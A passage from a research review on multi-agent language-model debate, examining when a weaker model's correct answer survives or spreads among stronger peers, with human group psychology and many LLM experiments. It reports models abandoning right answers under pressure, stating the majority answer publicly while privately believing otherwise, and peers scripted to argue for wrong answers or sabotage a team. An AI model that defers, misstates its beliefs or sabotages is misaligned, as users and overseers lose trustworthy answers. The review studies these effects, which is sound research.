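Seeing its own answer helps a model keep it, but labeling that answer as its own makes the model more likely to drop it. These results are compatible because the two experiments changed different things. One hid the model's answer, which removed it from the discussion. The other kept both answers but removed the labels, which made the model treat them more equally.

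The same experiment gives some evidence for persuasion. In one version, the peers stated a wrong bridge and the wrong answer that followed from it (the country is Italy and its capital is Rome). In another, they stated the right bridge but an obviously wrong answer (the country is Spain and its capital is Rome). Llama gave in 97% of the time in the first version and 8% in the second, Qwen3.6-27B 49% and 6%, and Gemma 52% and 24%. The models therefore don't accept just anything that three peers agree on, and an argument that conflicts with what they know can be less effective than no argument.

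### Which explanation fits a weaker model that is right?

In most cases, a model probably gives up a right answer because it defers when it is unsure. Seeing a different answer, even without an argument for it, is often enough to make a model switch. Models also give in more on hard tasks, which is where correct dissents tend to occur. But this deference isn't well calibrated, since arbitrary group names and the label "peer" change how much weight a model gives to the same answer.

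Compliance seems less important when a weaker model faces a single stronger one. In Ni and Zou's experiment, a single scripted peer that gave only an answer changed the models' answers in only 0–10% of cases. Compliance may matter more in groups, where withholding is also possible.

Persuasion may matter more in a pair. In Nilayam and colleagues' debates, one exchange with a stronger peer that argued for a wrong answer made weaker models drop 24–84% of their right answers. Models dropped only 0–10% when one scripted peer gave a wrong answer without reasons. The reasons, the difficulty of the questions or both could explain the difference, because the scripted peers contradicted facts that the models knew well, while the debates used mathematics problems that some of the models often got wrong.

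An experiment could separate the explanations by starting with real correct dissents and the stronger model's actual wrong solutions. It would first ask the weaker model again without showing it anything new, to measure how often its answer changes by itself. It would then make one change at a time to an ordinary exchange:

| Change | If persuasion explains the switch | If deference does | If compliance does |
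|---|---|---|---|
| Show only the stronger model's answer, without its reasoning | Far fewer switches | About as many | About as many |
| Vary the accuracy that the prompt gives for the other model | Little change | More switches when the stated accuracy is higher | Little change |
| Ask for the final answer in private | The wrong answer remains | The wrong answer remains | The right answer returns |

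The experiment should also include questions that only the stronger model gets right, to show whether each change affects corrections as well.

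## When can a right minority turn a whole group?

In a group of five that decides by majority vote, one member who alone has the right answer has to win over at least two others. Psychologists studied this problem in human groups decades before anyone ran debates between language models.

### How many right members does a group need?

Psychologists compare groups' answers against simple rules that predict the group's answer from the number of members who start out right. Under *truth wins*, one right member is enough for the group to answer correctly, while *truth needs support* requires at least two.

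The rules predict very different success rates. If each of four people independently has a 30% chance of solving a problem, a group that needs at least one right member will succeed 76% of the time. A group that needs at least two will succeed 35% of the time, and a group that needs at least three will succeed 8% of the time.

Laughlin and Ellis argued in 1986 that the number of right members a group needs depends on how easily a member can demonstrate the answer. They gave four conditions. The members must share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic, in which someone can prove the answer. The group must have enough information to solve the problem. The members who are wrong must be able to recognize the right answer when they see it explained. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. Mathematics problems come close to meeting all four conditions,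 and one right member was usually enough for these problems.

A weaker language model may well fail to meet the last condition, especially when its right answer was a lucky guess. The third condition is easier to meet because a stronger model should usually be able to follow a valid argument from a weaker one.

Groups don't always do as well as their best member, even when the evidence is in front of them. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, compared four-person groups with four people working separately on problems where they had to infer a rule. The groups found the right rule about as often as the second-best of the four individuals. If better solvers usually solve every problem that worse ones do, the second-best person solves the problems that at least two people can solve, so this result fits "truth needs support".

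The groups did match the best individual at rejecting implausible rules. A right minority may therefore be more likely to turn the group by showing what is wrong with the majority's answer than by only arguing for its own.

It's less clear that right members win by demonstrating that their answer is correct. Aramovich and Larson (2013) point out in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* that researchers often give this explanation, but few studies had directly observed the groups' discussions.

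### Rank and allies

A right answer also has less influence when it comes from someone of low rank. Torrance (1954), in *Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decisions in B-26 Crews*, studied bomber crews of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. Pilots influenced the crew's decisions more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners. This was true even when the pilot was wrong, and even when the task had little to do with flying.

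The gunner's position only partly resembles a weaker model's. Rank is poor evidence of who is right on a task unrelated to flying, but a model's accuracy on similar questions is much better evidence.

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch tested whether people would hold on to a right answer that nobody else in the room supported. Participants judged which of three lines matched another line after hearing several actors agree on a wrong answer. People working alone almost never made mistakes, but participants facing a unanimous group gave the wrong answer on about 37% of the trials where the actors did. The error rate rose from 13.6% with two actors to 31.8% with three.

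In Asch's experiments, one ally who answered correctly cut the participant's errors to about a quarter, even though the two were still heavily outnumbered. An ally who gave a different wrong answer from the majority's also helped, so much of the benefit seems to come from breaking the unanimity. Because Asch's actors followed a script, his experiments can show when a minority keeps its answer but not when it changes anyone else's.

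### A model of how a right minority grows

Mansuri and colleagues describe both processes in one mathematical model. Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, and both are simply right or wrong. In every round, each agent goes through the following steps:

1. It looks at the latest statements of the agents it can see and finds the majority answer.
2. If the majority agrees with its belief, it states that belief. If not, it withholds its belief and states the majority's answer with probability *c*, the withholding rate.
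3. If it withholds, it also adopts the majority's answer as its own belief with probability *a*, the internalization rate.
4. If it states its own belief, it may reconsider. The probability is *ρ* when every statement it sees disagrees with it, and proportionally lower when only some do. An agent that reconsiders ends up right with probability *r*.

In a large group that is almost entirely wrong, each right agent sees a wrong majority. If it speaks up, it reconsiders and becomes wrong with probability *ρ*(1 − *r*). But its statement also makes some wrong agents reconsider. If every agent sees *q* others, about *q* wrong agents see the statement, and it makes up 1/*q* of what each of them sees. Each therefore reconsiders with probability *ρ*/*q*, and together they produce *ρr* new right agents on average.

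The difference between this gain and loss is the *net correction rate*:

*γ* = *ρr* − *ρ*(1 − *r*) = *ρ*(2*r* − 1)

A share *c* of the right agents withhold, and a fraction *a* of those are lost. The remaining 1 − *c* speak, and each produces a net gain of *γ*. The right minority therefore changes in size by the factor

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*

It grows if this factor is above 1, which happens when withholding is below the threshold

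*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

For example, let *a* = 0.5, *ρ* = 0.75 and *r* = 0.9. Then *γ* = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the threshold is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. The table shows what happens to 100 right agents in a much larger group at withholding rates below and above the threshold.

| | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right agents at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Withhold and adopt the wrong answer | −15 | −35 |
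| Speak, then reconsider and become wrong | −5.25 | −2.25 |
| New right agents | +47.25 | +20.25 |
| Right agents afterwards | 127 | 83 |

The minority grows by 27% at the lower rate and shrinks by 17% at the higher one. This calculation counts newly right agents in the same round as the statements that prompted them. In the full equations, agents respond to statements from the previous round. In this example, that slows growth to about 19% a round and shrinkage to about 14%, but the threshold stays the same.

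A minority below the threshold may still have too few rounds to win over the group. A right minority of 5% would need about ten rounds to reach half the group, even if it kept growing by 27% a round, and most experiments with debating models stop after two to five.

Withholding does lasting damage only when agents also internalize the answer they state. With *a* = 0, the threshold is 1, because agents who conform in public remain right in private and can speak up later. But if agents who reconsider are no more likely to end up right than wrong, *γ* is zero or negative, and a right minority can't grow even if nobody withholds.

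The model also gives pessimistic results because it includes only one wrong answer. When wrong members are split among several answers, the right answer can be the most common one without a majority of the votes, so the same amount of withholding does less harm.

### Why there is no threshold when each agent sees only one other

The threshold appears only when each agent sees at least three others. The equations show why. With one visible peer, a right agent may conform to a wrong statement, but a wrong agent may also conform to a right one. When almost everyone is wrong, these gains and losses cancel, leaving only the effect of reconsidering, which favors the right answer as long as *γ* is positive.

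Withholding then slows the spread of the right answer but can't stop it unless every agent withholds all the time. With three visible peers, this balance disappears. A lone right statement is always outvoted two to one, so conformity only works against it.

This result depends on *γ* being positive, which isn't guaranteed for any particular pair. It also applies to a large group in which each member sees one other member, so it doesn't mean that a weaker model will eventually convince a single stronger one.

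### What happened in teams of language models

Mansuri and colleagues tested their predictions on nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini-3.8-flash. They used *hidden-profile* tasks, in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling information that its members hold separately. Five copies of one model acted as a hiring panel choosing between two candidates. The better candidate was the one with more positive findings in total.

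Every member saw a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger, who was the right choice. Each informed member also had four private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so its full evidence favored the stronger candidate five to four. Every other member had two private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so its evidence favored the weaker candidate four to three. The researchers generated 120 tasks, 30 each with zero, one, two and three informed members.

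The panel talked for three rounds. In each, a member could publish a recommendation and disclose one private finding, but couldn't write an argument. The researchers asked for each member's private answer in a separate query. They estimated *c*, *a* and *γ* from these records, then compared withholding with each team's threshold.

They also varied the instructions. One version asked for honest answers and told members that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement. A second gave no such instruction, and a third told members to value cohesion and defer to the group unless they were certain it was wrong. Members withheld more often as the instructions put more weight on agreement. Teams whose withholding rates were further above their thresholds improved less in accuracy through discussion.

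A second experiment tested whether withholding caused the difference. The researchers replaced every public answer from four models with the visible majority's answer, which nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Replacing every public answer with the model's private one helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three already gave nearly the same answers in public and in private. Making models reveal their private answers can't help much if they no longer hold the minority answer.

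### Why turning reasoning off helped

Models that reason before answering withheld less than the others but stayed above their thresholds under all three instructions. Their private answers tended to move to the majority along with their public ones, so their internalization rates were high and their thresholds low.

The researchers turned reasoning off in five models and set it to the lowest available level in Gemini-3.8-flash. Withholding didn't change consistently. Internalization fell or stayed the same, while net correction and the gain from discussion rose in all six models.

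Mansuri and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models internalize the majority's answer and keeps them from reconsidering a minority one. They also found that reasoning models mostly shared findings that supported their own choice, which may be a less worrying explanation for some of the internalization. An informed member starts with five findings for the right candidate and four for the wrong one. If two colleagues each share a new finding for the wrong candidate, the count becomes five to six, and a member that counts carefully should switch to the wrong candidate.

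The records fit this explanation. In most rounds where reasoning models switched to the majority's choice, the evidence they could see also favored that choice. Some of the switches classed as internalization in the model may therefore be sound reasoning from one-sided evidence. In that case, asking members to be braver would do little. It would help more to ask them to disclose findings that count against their own choice.

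GPT-4o-mini teams, by contrast, more often disclosed enough evidence to settle the question but were worse at using it. They still gained more from discussion than teams of stronger reasoning models. Disclosure matters unusually much in these tasks, though, because uninformed members can't find the answer without it. When every model has the same question and information, turning reasoning off would also make each model less accurate before the discussion starts.

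The relationship between withholding and gain also appeared on two other benchmarks, one of hidden-profile tasks and one of medical diagnoses. It was unclear on MuSiQue, where the estimated net correction rate was always negative. The mathematical model predicts no recovery from a wrong majority when that rate is negative, but the teams still gained a little. Their wrong answers were spread over many phrases, and members could see documents that others had disclosed. More generally, the mathematical model underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong majority, because it cannot represent a new piece of evidence that settles the question.

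### What changes when the minority is weaker

The model gives every agent the same rates, so it treats a right minority of weaker models like a right minority of stronger ones. Each team in the experiments consisted of copies of one model.

In a mixed group, how many members a right minority of weaker models lost or gained would depend on how easily the weaker models give in and how readily the stronger ones reconsider. The one-to-one debates described earlier suggest that both factors would hurt the minority. But once a weaker model convinces a stronger one, the minority gains a member that is probably harder to talk out of the answer. A mathematical model with separate rates of changing answers for each type of agent could show which effect matters more.

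### Escaping a wrong majority in logic puzzles

Wu and colleagues did mix stronger and weaker models. In their puzzles, each player is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who can do either. A team of three agents had to work out every player's role from what the players said. The agents first proposed complete solutions, then discussed one player at a time, with a chance to revise after each discussion. Finally, they voted on each role, and GPT-5 broke any ties.

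Agents that started in a right majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. Gemini-2.5-flash ended up right in 34.4% of the cases where it started in a wrong majority, and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%. In one of its teams, the weaker Gemini-2.5-flash-lite did so in only 3.6%.

These figures show how often members leave a wrong majority, so the 30–34% range is the more relevant one when a weaker model is right and two stronger ones agree on a wrong answer. It's only a rough guide, because the remaining member might also have been wrong, and the models had different teammates. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite's rate varied considerably from team to team.

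On the easiest puzzles, those with four players, an agent that alone had the right answer must have won fairly often. Before the debate, the average agent solved 35.3% of these puzzles, so three agents produced about 106 complete solutions per 100 puzzles. A vote at that stage solved only 17.3%. Two agents with the full solution would have decided the vote, so at most 17 puzzles in 100 had two or three right agents, and these account for at most 52 of the 106 solutions. The remaining solutions, at least 54, must have come from puzzles that exactly one agent solved.

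After the debate, the teams solved 69.3%. Even if that included all 46 of the other puzzles, they solved at least 23 of the 54 (43%) where one agent had started out right. That is much higher than the escape rates suggest, and it fits Laughlin and Ellis's account. A role assignment either fits the statements or leads to a contradiction, so a right agent can demonstrate its answer step by step. But the lone right agent was probably the strongest member in most of these cases, and GPT-5's tie-breaking may have helped.

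Wu and colleagues also tested whether having a weak agent in the minority affected a team's final accuracy. In a regression on 745 observations that controlled for the team's initial accuracy, the estimated effect was 0.003, with a standard error of 0.014. The effect of having a strong agent in the minority was also too small to distinguish from zero. Teams agreed less, however, when either kind of agent started in the minority.

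Weak agents' right answers may still have made a difference. The regression combines cases where only the weak agent was right with cases where only the weak agent was wrong, so benefits in the first group could have offset harm in the second.

Wu and colleagues also had a separate model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of each argument. On eight-player puzzles, teammates ended up right 93% of the time after a highly rated argument from the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 80% after one from the stronger GPT-5-mini. Wu and colleagues suggest that weak models are worse at judging arguments, which would explain why a strong model's teammates benefit less. It's also possible that GPT-4.1-mini produced good arguments mainly on the easier steps.

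### Does an ally help a model keep its answer?

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, tested something like Asch's ally in debates on hard mathematics problems. In each three-model panel, one model followed instructions to argue for a wrong answer while the other two answered honestly. For problems that both honest models initially got right, the researchers measured how often at least one of the two models was wrong after five rounds. For comparison, they ran panels with three honest copies of the same model.

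| Honest members | Dishonest member | Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | GPT-4.1, mathematics | GPT-4.1, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | None | 13.6% | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| Two copies | Another copy | 30.8% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| One copy and GPT-OSS-120B | Another copy | 6.1% | 5.4% | 2.6% |

Replacing one honest Llama with GPT-OSS-120B, a model from another family, cut the losses from 31% to 6%. The effect was smaller for GPT-4.1 but in the same direction.

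Part of the drop from 30.8% to 6.1% comes from a change in which models are counted. The 30.8% is how often at least one of two Llamas goes wrong, while the 6.1% covers one Llama and GPT-OSS-120B, which may be harder to mislead. Each of the two Llamas must go wrong at least 15.4% of the time on average. If GPT-OSS-120B never changed its answer and had no effect on Llama, Llama would still be expected to go wrong at least 15.4% of the time. The observed 6.1% is well below that, which suggests that GPT-OSS-120B did help. But the two panels' initially right answers also cover different problems, and the ones that both Llama and GPT-OSS-120B solve are probably easier.

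The comparison also differs from Asch's because his participant went from having no allies to having one, and remained in the minority. Llama had an ally with the right answer in both panels, so the honest members always outnumbered the dishonest one two to one. The experiment therefore shows that a different model can be a better ally than another copy of Llama, but not that an ally lets a minority resist a larger group. GPT-OSS-120B is also stronger than Llama at these problems, so we can't tell whether its independence or its ability made the difference.

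Such an ally is hard to find when a weaker model is alone in being right, because other models often share the stronger model's mistakes. Adding a model that shares them would only strengthen the wrong majority.

### People and models that hear both sides

A speaker who is right may be more persuasive if the listener hears a full argument from each side and has no majority to follow. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. The judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

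| Judge | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People improved by 16 points. They didn't improve when a single expert model argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time. Hearing the opposing case therefore seems to matter more than hearing an expert.

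The contrast in the paper's title is too sharp, since GPT-5.2 also improved. Most of the models already answered correctly before the debate, so they had little room to improve. The researchers chose the human participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Even after the debate, people were less accurate than every model in the table except Gemma. The debate cut Gemma's accuracy by a third, which is the clearest warning about weak judges.

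Carro and colleagues tried to separate knowledge from persuasion by giving models a true or false belief in the prompt. GPT-4o then improved from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. A model that kept its false belief may only have been following the prompt's instruction to judge from that perspective.

The judges then talked to each other, so those with the right answer could again be outnumbered. In one experiment, discussion did not make people more accurate. After reading the debate, 63.0% of participants had the right answer, and after discussing it in small groups, 62.2% did.

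Discussion among models mostly favored the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these rates were 53.8% and 5.1%. For panels that didn't have to reach a consensus, the next table shows whether it mattered who was right.

| Panel | Right minority judges who gave up their answer | Wrong minority judges who became right |
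|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In mixed panels, the reverse was true, although the difference between the two kinds of panel was statistically significant only with seven judges. Discussion also raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in the mixed panels of seven.

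The researchers gave the judges in the mixed panels different demographic personas as well as different models. The results aren't broken down by which model was in the minority, so a weaker judge that was right may have done worse than these averages. The results are also better evidence of whether a minority judge keeps its answer than of whether it persuades others. A right minority turns the group only when judges in the wrong majority change their answers, and majority judges rarely did.

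## Do teams that mix strong and weak models do better than their best member?

A team can beat its average member and a simple vote but still do worse than its best member would alone. Anyone who knows which member is best can run it by itself and skip the discussion, so the team has to beat that member's score. Even this test favors the team, because a team of four uses several times as much computing as one model. A stricter test gives the best member the same amount of computing, for example by letting it answer several times or check its own work.

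### Four models, four rounds

Pappu and colleagues gave teams of four different models, with no assigned roles, 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The members first answered alone. They then shared their answers, talked for four rounds in a random speaking order and answered again, and the majority's answer became the team's.

Some members were much weaker than others. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, GPT-5 got 29% right on its own, and its three teammates each got 12.5–15%. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, members' scores ranged from 33.5% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 73.5% (GPT-4o-mini).

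| Benchmark | Best member alone | Vote without discussion | Team after discussion | Team told who the expert is | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 83% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78% | 73% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 44% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 14% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
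| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 61% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

Without any hint about who was right, the teams finished below their best member on all five benchmarks. On four of them the difference was at most two questions in 100, which is too small to distinguish from a tie. On the fifth, MATH-500, it was 10.5 points. Two other protocols, an ordinary debate and one that let members stay silent when they had nothing to add, did about as well. Across the three protocols and five benchmarks, the team beat its best member three times, by at most 2 points, tied once and lost 11 times.

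Discussion beat a plain vote on every benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam it raised the score from 14% to 28%, but GPT-5 would have scored 29% alone. Discussion probably helped mainly by spreading GPT-5's right answers to models that would otherwise have outvoted it. The same transfer of capability makes review look effective when the author is the weaker model.

Pappu and colleagues report much larger losses, of 6.3–41.1%, because they compare the team with the last column of the table. Their figures measure how much of the members' combined knowledge the team failed to use. For Humanity's Last Exam, the calculation is (47.5 − 28) / 47.5 = 41.1%, although the team scored one point lower than GPT-5 alone.

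### Telling the team who the expert is

For the results in the fifth column of the table, the researchers told the team which member was the expert on each question. The expert was a member that had answered the question correctly, chosen at random if there were several. If no member was right, it was the one with the highest overall accuracy. A model that was weak overall therefore became the expert whenever it alone had the right answer.

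These teams beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 8 points. A real team could not have its expert named for it, because that requires the answer key. The result still shows how much a team gains when someone points out the right answer and the members only have to accept it.

The last column minus the first is the most that the other three members could add to the best one. Teams that knew which member was the expert achieved 78% of this gain on SimpleQA, 46% on GPQA Diamond, 38% on Humanity's Last Exam, 27% on MATH-500 and none on MMLU Pro. These are net figures, so a team may have adopted more of the weaker members' right answers than these percentages suggest and lost some of the best member's.

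The wording of the hint may explain part of the variation. On SimpleQA, the prompt described the expert's first answer as "known to be correct for this question". On GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, it only called one member the "relative expert on this topic", which left open the possibility that another member was right. The largest loss among teams given the hint was 24.2%. The paper's abstract and conclusion suggest that teams lose up to 41.1% by the same measure even when they know who the expert is, but that figure comes from teams without the hint.

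### Averaging good advice with bad

Pappu and colleagues also used three exercises that psychologists designed for human teams. In two, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. Each team consisted of copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, copies of GPT-4o-mini, or two of each, and one member received the information needed for a good ranking. The table shows how far each ranking was from the ideal one, so lower is better.

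| Task | Expert alone | Four experts together | One expert, not named | One expert, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon crash | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Fire at sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Four experts did about as well together as one expert alone, so discussion did little harm. The error rose when only one of the four had the information, and naming the expert helped clearly only in the student election. Even when members were told to copy the expert exactly, the moon team's error was 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert in that test.

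The transcripts suggest this may happen because members compromise with the expert instead of deferring. In one moon exercise, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another member called the expert's points valid but still proposed 8th place as a compromise. In the moon and student tasks, teams did worse relative to their expert when members compromised more, and better when they deferred more. The fire task showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

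Team members can compromise between two positions in a ranking, but not between answers B and D on a multiple-choice test. Compromise therefore can't fully explain why teams lose correct answers on the five benchmarks, where the expert either persuades enough members or is outvoted.

Larger teams fell further behind the expert. Pappu and colleagues tested teams of two, four and eight, and the correlation between team size and the shortfall was 0.32 to 0.59, depending on the task and on whether the team knew who the expert was. But each team had only one expert, so the expert's share of the team fell from a half to an eighth. The result therefore shows the harm from adding uninformed members, and a team that added members as good as the expert might not do worse.

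Compromise may also protect a team from sabotage. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's ranking hardly suffered. They suggest that the same averaging that dilutes an expert's influence also dilutes a saboteur's. This is plausible, but they ran each of these tests only three times, with no expert in the team.

### Older small models, with and without debate

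Wynn and colleagues compared debate with a vote on the same members' first answers. They used GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all far behind current models, and averaged five runs of 100 questions per benchmark. In the table, the score before the arrow is from the vote and the score after it is from two rounds of debate.

| Team | Commonsense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
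| One GPT alone | 74.8 | 82.6 | 93.2 |
| Three GPTs | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPTs, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| Two GPTs, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT, two Llamas | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One GPT, two Mistrals | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

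Seven kinds of mixed team, two of them without GPT, debated questions in three subjects, giving 21 results. In 20 of these, the team scored lower after debate than its best member did alone. The exception was a team of two GPTs and a Llama in mathematics, which scored 94.6% against its best member's 93.2%, but a team of three GPTs did about as well (94.4%).

Debate improved on the vote in only six of the 21 cases. Five of those were in teams where the strongest model was outnumbered, such as one GPT with two Llamas in mathematics. The Llamas could outvote GPT when they shared a wrong answer, but in a debate GPT's arguments could change their answers. GPT apparently had less success with the Mistrals, since debate lowered the score of the team with one GPT and two Mistrals in all three subjects.

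A mixed team can beat its best member by voting and still do worse than a team made up only of copies of that member. In mathematics, one Llama scored 76.4%, two Llamas and a Mistral scored 82.6% by voting, and three Llamas scored 87.6%. The gain came from asking several times, and replacing one Llama with the weaker Mistral lost almost half of it. Debate then removed the rest, leaving the mixed team at 75.8%, slightly below one Llama.

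### A stronger model that gained from a weaker one

In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) report that a mixed team did clearly better than its best member. They paired Qwen3-32B with a weaker reasoning model of the same size, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question included the causal relationships and probabilities needed to answer it.

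A randomly chosen model answered first. The second model looked for flaws in that answer, and if it agreed, the debate ended. If it disagreed, the first model could change or defend its answer, and after a defense the second model had the last word. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4%. On questions about what would have happened if something had been different, it rose from 71.5% to 80.4%.

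The published scores after debate are 89.4% for Qwen3 and 87.5% for DeepSeek, and they seem to cover different questions. If both covered every question, the 148 debates that ended without agreement could separate the models by at most 1.5 points, but the gap is 1.9. More likely, each score covers the half of the questions on which that model spoke first. Across both halves, the pair got about 88.4% right, some 4 points more than Qwen3 alone.

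The pair therefore beats its best member, and the gain over thousands of questions isn't due to chance. But it may not beat that member given the same amount of computing. Vamosi and Forkert didn't let Qwen3 criticize its own answers or debate a second Qwen3, and they skipped several other comparisons because the main experiment already took 380 hours. Such a control can change the conclusion. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that ten copies of one small model did better when each corrected its own work alone than when they debated.

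This control is more important because DeepSeek wrote 100 characters or fewer in 22.6% of its turns, often just "yes" or "no". Qwen3 may have improved partly because disagreement led it to recheck its answers, whether or not DeepSeek gave a good reason. DeepSeek would still have contributed by showing which answers needed rechecking.

The task also suits debate unusually well. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so whenever the models disagree, one of them is right. The formal rules let a model point to the exact step where the other went wrong, and one correct person can convince a human group under similar conditions.

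### When a judge picks the answer

*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) tested teams without discussion. Three models each wrote a response to 42 open-ended tasks, from software design to fiction and policy, and three other models chose the best response. The researchers then compared the chosen response with a single response from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means that judges found the two equally good.

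| Team | How the final response arose | Win rate, same judges | Win rate, new judges | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku | Judges chose | 0.929 | 0.726 | 1.0 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges chose | 0.810 | 0.611 | 2.5 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges chose | 0.512 | 0.500 | 2.0 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Members voted | 0.496 | 0.506 | 1.9 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A model blended all three | 0.179 | 0.312 | 1.9 |

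The team with Haiku, a much weaker and cheaper model, did best. The first column of win rates is inflated because the same judges chose the team's response and compared it with Opus's. With new judges, the team's advantage over a single Opus roughly halved, but the teams' ranking barely changed.

This experiment does control for computing. Three copies of Opus with the same judges cost twice as much as the team with Haiku and did no better than one Opus. But it doesn't compare each team with its best member, because the baseline was always Opus. If the judges preferred Gemini's responses, a team containing Gemini would beat Opus by choosing Gemini's response every time, without any contribution from Haiku.

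Replacing GPT-5.4 with Haiku changed the mix of companies as well as the third member's ability. Maryanskyy and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and call it exploratory. They suggest that a weak response makes the best one stand out more, but the win rates don't show whose response the judges chose. The evidence for choosing one response over blending them is much firmer, since the judges' choice did better in all 42 tasks.

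*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) applies both tests together, comparing teams of two different models with the best team built from any single model at the same cost. The largest gains from mixing shrank in this comparison but did not disappear. The two largest losses also remained, both on SWEBench, where agents fix real software problems. Mixing models can therefore improve results without raising the cost, but it isn't a safe default.

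### Teams that share findings

In longer tasks, a member can help even if the team doesn't choose its final answer. It may notice a bug or find a useful document, and the others can check the finding and build on it.

Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave teams of three agents a shared code repository and a message board. Each of the seven tasks contained a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. The agents could read and change the code but had no answer key. Mixed teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash diagnosed this conflict between the test and a correct repair in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three Sols.

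In the mixed teams, Sol tended to post the first diagnosis, Fable to remind the others of the rules and report the problem to a human, and Gemini to check the claims. Agents usually inspected the code themselves before acting on a teammate's post, so a member's observation needed one willing teammate to check it rather than majority support.

The numbers are small enough that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time if the runs were independent. They weren't fully independent, because each team type repeated the same seven tasks. Zhang doesn't compare the mixed teams with teams of three Fables or with any member alone. Fable might have found every contradiction without help, in which case mixing helped only by adding a better model to the team.

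*AgentFugue* (2026) measures how much each model gains from working in a team of agents that research long tasks and share their findings through a common hub. The researchers started with a small Qwen3.5 model and added DeepSeek-v4-Flash, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5 in turn. The weaker models gained more than 10 points from the full team, and Kimi, the strongest, also gained a few. The agents at first searched more when the second model joined, which the researchers attribute to the new model proposing different places to look.

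Here the best member benefited from working with weaker ones, without being told who was right. But the comparison is between one agent and a team of four. Teams of identical agents also improved as they grew, so four Kimis might have done better than the mixed team.

### When is a weaker member worth including?

Maryanskyy and colleagues offer a formula that makes these results easier to compare. Let *M* be the members' average score, *B* the best member's score and *O* the score under perfect choice. Choosing a member at random gives *M*. To match the best member, the team has to cover this share of the distance from *M* to *O*:

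required share = (*B* − *M*) / (*O* − *M*)

The next table applies the formula to the teams of Pappu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Required share | Achieved by a vote | Achieved by discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| SimpleQA | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
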